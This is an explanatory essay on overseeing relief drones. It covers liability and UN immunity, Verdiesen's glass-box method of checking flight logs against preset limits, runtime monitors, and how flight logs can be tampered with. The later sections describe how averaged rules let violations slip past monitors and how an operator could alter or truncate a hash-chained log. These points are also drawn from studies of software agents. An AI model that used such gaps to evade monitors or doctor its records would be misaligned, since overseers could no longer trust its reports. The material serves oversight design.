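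The pilot could explain most of it, but she doesn't know who he is. The local police can't easily question him, and no country is likely to extradite someone over a broken wrist. His home country's aviation authority could act against his licence, if he needed one.

The company is her best chance of compensation. It has no immunity, and UN contracts normally require contractors to carry liability insurance and cover claims against the agency. The company also holds the flight log and the motor's maintenance record. But if it has no office or property in her country, she might win in a local court and then have to enforce the judgment in Europe, which would cost far more than three months of a tailor's income. A 1952 treaty makes operators of foreign aircraft liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault, but most countries never joined it.

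She can't sue the agency unless it agrees. Under a 1946 convention the United Nations is immune from every form of legal process, so that governments can't use their courts to put pressure on it. The convention also obliges the UN to provide some other way of settling private claims, but an outsider has no easy way to enforce that duty. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN declined to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity. One broken wrist would be much cheaper to settle, and the agency would probably want to avoid bad publicity, but the choice would be its own. (An ordinary charity has no such immunity.)

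Her own government could ground the drones and demand the log, but its position is awkward because it approved the flight and wants the medicines to keep coming. It may even have to pay, because UNICEF's standard agreement with host countries requires the government to handle claims that other people bring against UNICEF and cover the cost, unless the government and UNICEF agree that gross negligence or wilful misconduct was the cause.

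Many aid agencies run a hotline or help desk, and those that adopt the Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code, commit to welcoming complaints and dealing with them. A person with a complaint would probably start with a hotline, because it is free and its staff speak her language. But the staff work for the agency and usually handle missing food rations or reports of abuse. In Bovens's terms, she can question the agency through the hotline, but the agency keeps the power to judge its own answer.

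If the software labels a wrecked house as undamaged and no inspector comes, the family may blame bad luck or favouritism. They won't ask for the image or the name of the person who checked it, because they don't know the label exists. Emergency managers could publish the labels by address and invite corrections, but this would also show thieves which houses are damaged. Sending each household only its own label would avoid that problem.

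### The grid for relief drones

| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | National permission, guided by ICAO; test corridors; ICRC guidance on data | Government assigns mapping flights and bans others, as in Jamaica; no independent body watches a cargo flight | Authority can ground an operator; agencies commission evaluations; UN immunity limits claims |
| Socio-technical | Training of pilots and of people who use the maps; information for communities | Distant pilot supervises cargo flights; a specialist checks damage labels | Complaint lines, run by the agencies themselves |
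| Technical | Route, risk assessment, packaging and lost-link procedure | Automatic return or end of flight; the damage software gives no warning of unsuitable images | Flight logs, held by the operator; images and labels that others could compare |

The pilot of a cargo drone can redirect it only while the link works, and can't look down to check for a crowd below. A specialist who checks damage maps has more time than the pilot and can withhold a bad result, as the researchers did at Dekle Beach, but few people have the expertise, and a large hurricane could produce hundreds of maps.

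Jamaica came fairly close to live institutional oversight, since the government decided who flew and where. But it delegated much of the coordination to Jamaica Flying Labs, which also flew many of the missions. That made sense in an emergency, when the same few people know how to do both jobs. An aviation authority official with the power to stop flights would have added an independent check.

Governance of relief drones is weakest after use. When a robotaxi injures somebody in California, the company has an office there, holds a permit it could lose, and is subject to the state's courts. Relief drones often fly where none of this is true of their operators. UNICEF's *Summative Evaluation of Impact of using Drones on Population Health* (2021) assessed a pilot project in Malawi for its relevance, effectiveness, efficiency and sustainability. Donors can use it to judge whether their money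 was well spent, but it doesn't give an injured person a hearing. Host governments already decide who may fly, so they could fix part of this before the next flood by requiring every foreign operator to name a local representative, print a telephone number on the drone, and carry insurance that pays for injuries without proof of fault.

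## Checking a flight that nobody can watch

Smoke, hills or a damaged phone network can cut a drone off from its operator mid-flight. A lost-link routine may bring it home, but until then nobody can see where it is or correct it. In 2021 Verdiesen and colleagues proposed keeping some oversight of such flights by having people set measurable limits before take-off and compare the flight with them after landing. Verdiesen developed the proposal further in her 2024 dissertation.

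*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) had developed the underlying method for AI systems in general. The method checks only what goes into a system and what comes out. This suits drones because manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people who check a flight may not have the skills to understand it anyway. Verdiesen and colleagues assume no contact during the flight, but they would extend the limits to cover the flight if contact were possible.

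### Turning a value into a number

In the first stage, interpretation, people turn a value such as privacy into norms (rules about what to do or avoid) and then into measurable limits. At each step, they decide what concretely counts as respecting the value in a particular setting. In an example from Aler Tubella and colleagues, a bank respects mortgage applicants' privacy if it asks only for information they already give the tax agency. Other people might set a different limit, but they can at least see the one the bank chose.

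Verdiesen and colleagues want everyone involved in a drone's deployment to help set the norms, including the operators, because some norms apply to them. For example, an operator may have to obtain permission or check the weather. Deploying the drone in a new place or for a new purpose requires new norms.

Suppose a relief drone is to map flood damage in a valley where the phone network is down. A camp for displaced people lies near its route, and helicopters will start work later that morning. The team sets four limits (all the numbers in this example are invented):

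| Value | Norm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Stay in the airspace that the authority reserved | Inside a block of 12 by 6 km |
| Safety | Fly lower than the helicopters | At most 100 m above the ground |
| Privacy | Keep away from people in the camp | At least 500 m from the nearest tent |
| Safety | Land before the helicopters start | At most 45 minutes in the air |

### Comparing the log with the limits

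In the observation stage, a person or a program tests whether the flight met each limit. The relief drone lands after 38 minutes. Its log shows that it stayed inside the block and never rose above 92 metres, so it met three of the limits. It flew at 15 metres per second and recorded its position every 10 seconds. This is the part of the log from when it passed the camp:

| Time | Height (m) | Distance to the nearest tent (m) |
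|---|---|---|
| 09:14:20 | 80 | 602 |
| 09:14:30 | 80 | 500 |
| 09:14:40 | 80 | 427 |
| 09:14:50 | 80 | 400 |
| 09:15:00 | 80 | 427 |
| 09:15:10 | 80 | 500 |
| 09:15:20 | 80 | 602 |

The drone broke the privacy limit for 40 seconds. Verdiesen's procedure also compares the flight with the planned route, and here the two match, so the mistake was in the plan. The team had used a week-old map that showed the nearest tent 550 metres from the route. After the map was made, families had put up tents 150 metres closer.

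The evaluator found the violation only because the camp's manager had supplied a new map that morning. The evaluator could also have missed it if the drone had recorded its position only once a minute, because the log might then have contained only the first and last rows of the table.

More thorough checks take longer and can delay the next flight. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that a team could do some of these checks at random intervals or replace a requirement that is too hard to check.

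### Calling the operator to account

In the review stage, a forum holds the operator to account. Verdiesen lists courts, parliaments, auditors and professional supervisory bodies as possible forums. She leaves out public opinion because it has no formal power to judge or punish.

For the relief flight, the forum could be the aviation authority that gave permission. The operator would have to explain why the team relied on an old map. The authority might suspend flights until the team adopts a new rule, such as getting a map from the camp's manager on the day of each flight or staying 1,000 metres from the camp. Someone should also tell the people in the camp what the drone filmed, but the limits didn't provide for that.

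A review can also show that a limit was badly worded. Verdiesen imagines an autonomous weapon that may attack only if it is 99 percent confident that it has identified its targets. It identifies one person with 97 percent confidence and two with 100 percent, then attacks all three. The weapon met the limit as programmed because the average was 99 percent, even though its confidence in one of the identifications was too low. Auditors discover this after the attack, too late to protect that person, but the developers can correct the requirement before the next mission.

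### The Petri net model

To show that the method could work in practice, Verdiesen and colleagues modelled the procedure for a military surveillance drone as a coloured Petri net. Ink & Switch, a software research group, explains how such nets work. Circles, called places, represent conditions or resources, and a token in a circle can show that its condition holds. Rectangles, called transitions, represent events. An event can happen only when the places leading into it hold the tokens it needs. The event uses up those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. In a coloured net, the tokens also carry data, and a guard can block an event if the data doesn't meet a condition. The relief team could use a guard to block route planning if the map is more than a day old.

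In the military model, planning goes through these steps:

1. Check that a map is available and the weather is good enough. If not, request a map or replan the mission.
2. Check three criteria: the area of operations, a restricted zone and an area where an enemy may jam signals. If information is missing, request it.
3. Calculate a flight path that meets the criteria.
4. Ask for approval. If the answer is no, deal with the reason before continuing.
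5. Request a drone, fly the mission and return the drone to the pool.

After the flight, an evaluator checks the three criteria and the flight path by hand, in parallel. Both results go into a debriefing report for the review.

The net represents the procedure, not the drone's movement through the air. It shows that people can arrange the steps so that a violation ends up in the report, but it doesn't test whether they would notice one in a real log. Verdiesen and colleagues call it a "toy example". A computer could search every state the net can reach to check, for example, whether any sequence of events leads to a launch without approval. Verdiesen describes software for such a search and suggests having drone experts check the model, but leaves both for later research.

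A plain Petri net also can't show how often something goes wrong. Researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory developed a more elaborate kind in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. With enough data on relief flights, a similar model might estimate how often old maps lead to violations.

### What a limit leaves out

The hardest part of the method, turning values into norms, is still largely untested. Verdiesen asked experts which values mattered to them in the use of an autonomous weapon, but didn't turn their answers into norms for the model. The model instead uses existing Dutch military rules about where a drone may fly, which are already close to measurable limits.

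Privacy is much harder to measure. A drone 500 metres from a tent can still film people's faces with a strong zoom lens, so the relief team could meet its limit without protecting anyone's privacy. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that looks for cases where a system can follow every rule and still do something undesirable. The tool also finds rules that conflict. For example, if the relief drone's lost-link routine made it climb to 120 metres, the drone would break its height limit whenever it lost contact.

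A measurable substitute for a norm can also miss the norm's purpose. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) translates a ban on "careless or reckless" flying into a check for earlier violations. This check would pass a reckless beginner and fail a careful pilot with one old violation. Translating every rule would also be impractical. The Rules of the Air run to some 15,000 words, and people can interpret some passages in several ways, according to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023).

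Limits can also be too strict. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a cap on mortgage rates at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, which becomes very difficult to maintain if that rate falls to zero. Similarly, a rule that keeps drones 500 metres from a camp would stop a drone from delivering insulin there.

Written limits are easier to challenge than a decision that stays in an operator's head. But a neat report may persuade people more than it should. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which proposes a different framework also called Glassbox, warns that structured, auditable records may carry more authority than an AI model's bare output, so mistakes in the rules behind them matter more. For example, an official who reads that a flight met all four limits may not ask who chose them.

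### Monitors that work during the flight

Verdiesen and colleagues place observation in the "during use" column of the oversight grid. In their model, however, the comparison happens after the flight, too late to prevent harm, so the gap in operator control remains.

A runtime monitor can do some of the checking during the flight. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) explains that this is a program that compares a system's behaviour with written rules while the system runs. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes such monitors as central to continuous safety assurance, and notes that small drones undergo less thorough and less standardised design checks than larger aircraft.

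Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues built monitors for the German aircraft manufacturer Volocopter and tested some of them on a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kilograms (*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, 2024). The monitors could use the same written rules to check the aircraft during a flight and its log files afterwards. Only the software that connected the rules to the data had to change. A relief team could also apply its 500-metre rule during a flight and afterwards.

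The wording of the rules still matters. In a simple example from Baumeister and colleagues, the monitor raises an alert if a drone's average altitude over the past minute exceeds 300. A drone that spent 50 seconds at 280 and 10 seconds at 390 would average about 298, so the monitor would not raise an alert.

Volocopter's monitor alerts a remote operator, which doesn't help if the connection is down. A drone that has lost contact needs a monitor that can trigger a response by itself. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes a geofence rule for autonomous aircraft, with thresholds for the distance and time left before the aircraft reaches the boundary. With 5 seconds' warning, the relief drone would have 75 metres to turn.

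Drones that choose their own search plans also need a safe default. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) use language models to interpret clues in searches for missing people. When they asked a model twice whether a blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, they got one yes and one no. Their system can send a person a request to approve a flight into prohibited airspace. A drone without a connection can't receive that approval, so its default should be to stay out.

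A monitor and a check after landing catch different problems:

| What goes wrong | On-board monitor | Check after landing |
|---|---|---|
| Wind pushes the drone off its route | Can turn it back in time | Finds the deviation in the log |
| The camp has grown since the team got its map | Uses the old map and does nothing | Finds the violation if the evaluator has a newer map |
| The drone's satellite positioning is wrong | May not react | May miss the violation without another source |
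| The drone crashes and the log is lost | May have acted before the crash | Has no log to examine |

A ground station can also enforce a boundary. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes one that receives a drone's position and jams its radio link if the drone goes too far. The system responded in about one second and could disconnect a small drone with 95 percent accuracy within 50 metres. It wouldn't help with the relief flight, because the station needs the drone to transmit its position and the link it would jam is already down.

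### Whether the log can be trusted

Everything the evaluator finds depends on the log, and some drones don't keep one. A participant in a focus group for *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (2026) said that "lots of cheap $50 drones don't contain any flight recording information". If there is a log, the operator usually holds it and may have a reason to change it.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) recommends accurate timestamps, comparison with other data and techniques such as hash chains. In a hash chain, the recorder computes a short code from each entry and the code before it. If the operator later changed the distance recorded at 09:14:50 from 400 to 510 metres, the code for that entry and all later codes would no longer match.

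An operator with full control of the recorder might recompute the codes, or delete everything after 09:14:20 and blame a fault. The remaining entries would still form a valid chain. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which applies similar methods to software agents, investigators need copies stored elsewhere to detect that the end of a log is missing after someone has compromised the system. A drone that has lost its connection can't send copies during the unwatched part of the flight, but it could automatically send the latest code to the authority as soon as it reconnects, before the operator can reach the recorder.

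Airliners avoid much of this problem because the crew doesn't control the recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that the manufacturer seals a flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it, whereas trusting a logbook means trusting the crew that writes it. An aviation authority could require a sealed recorder on drones that fly out of sight, although the extra cost and weight might be hard to justify for the smallest ones.

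Even a sealed recorder can preserve false information. *Spectrum of Liability* (2026), a study of evidence from ships, calls for recording data closer to its source, including the radio signals that reach a ship's receivers. If someone sent a drone false satellite signals, its log could be complete and unaltered but show the wrong route. The evaluator might detect the error by comparing landmarks in the drone's photographs with the logged positions.
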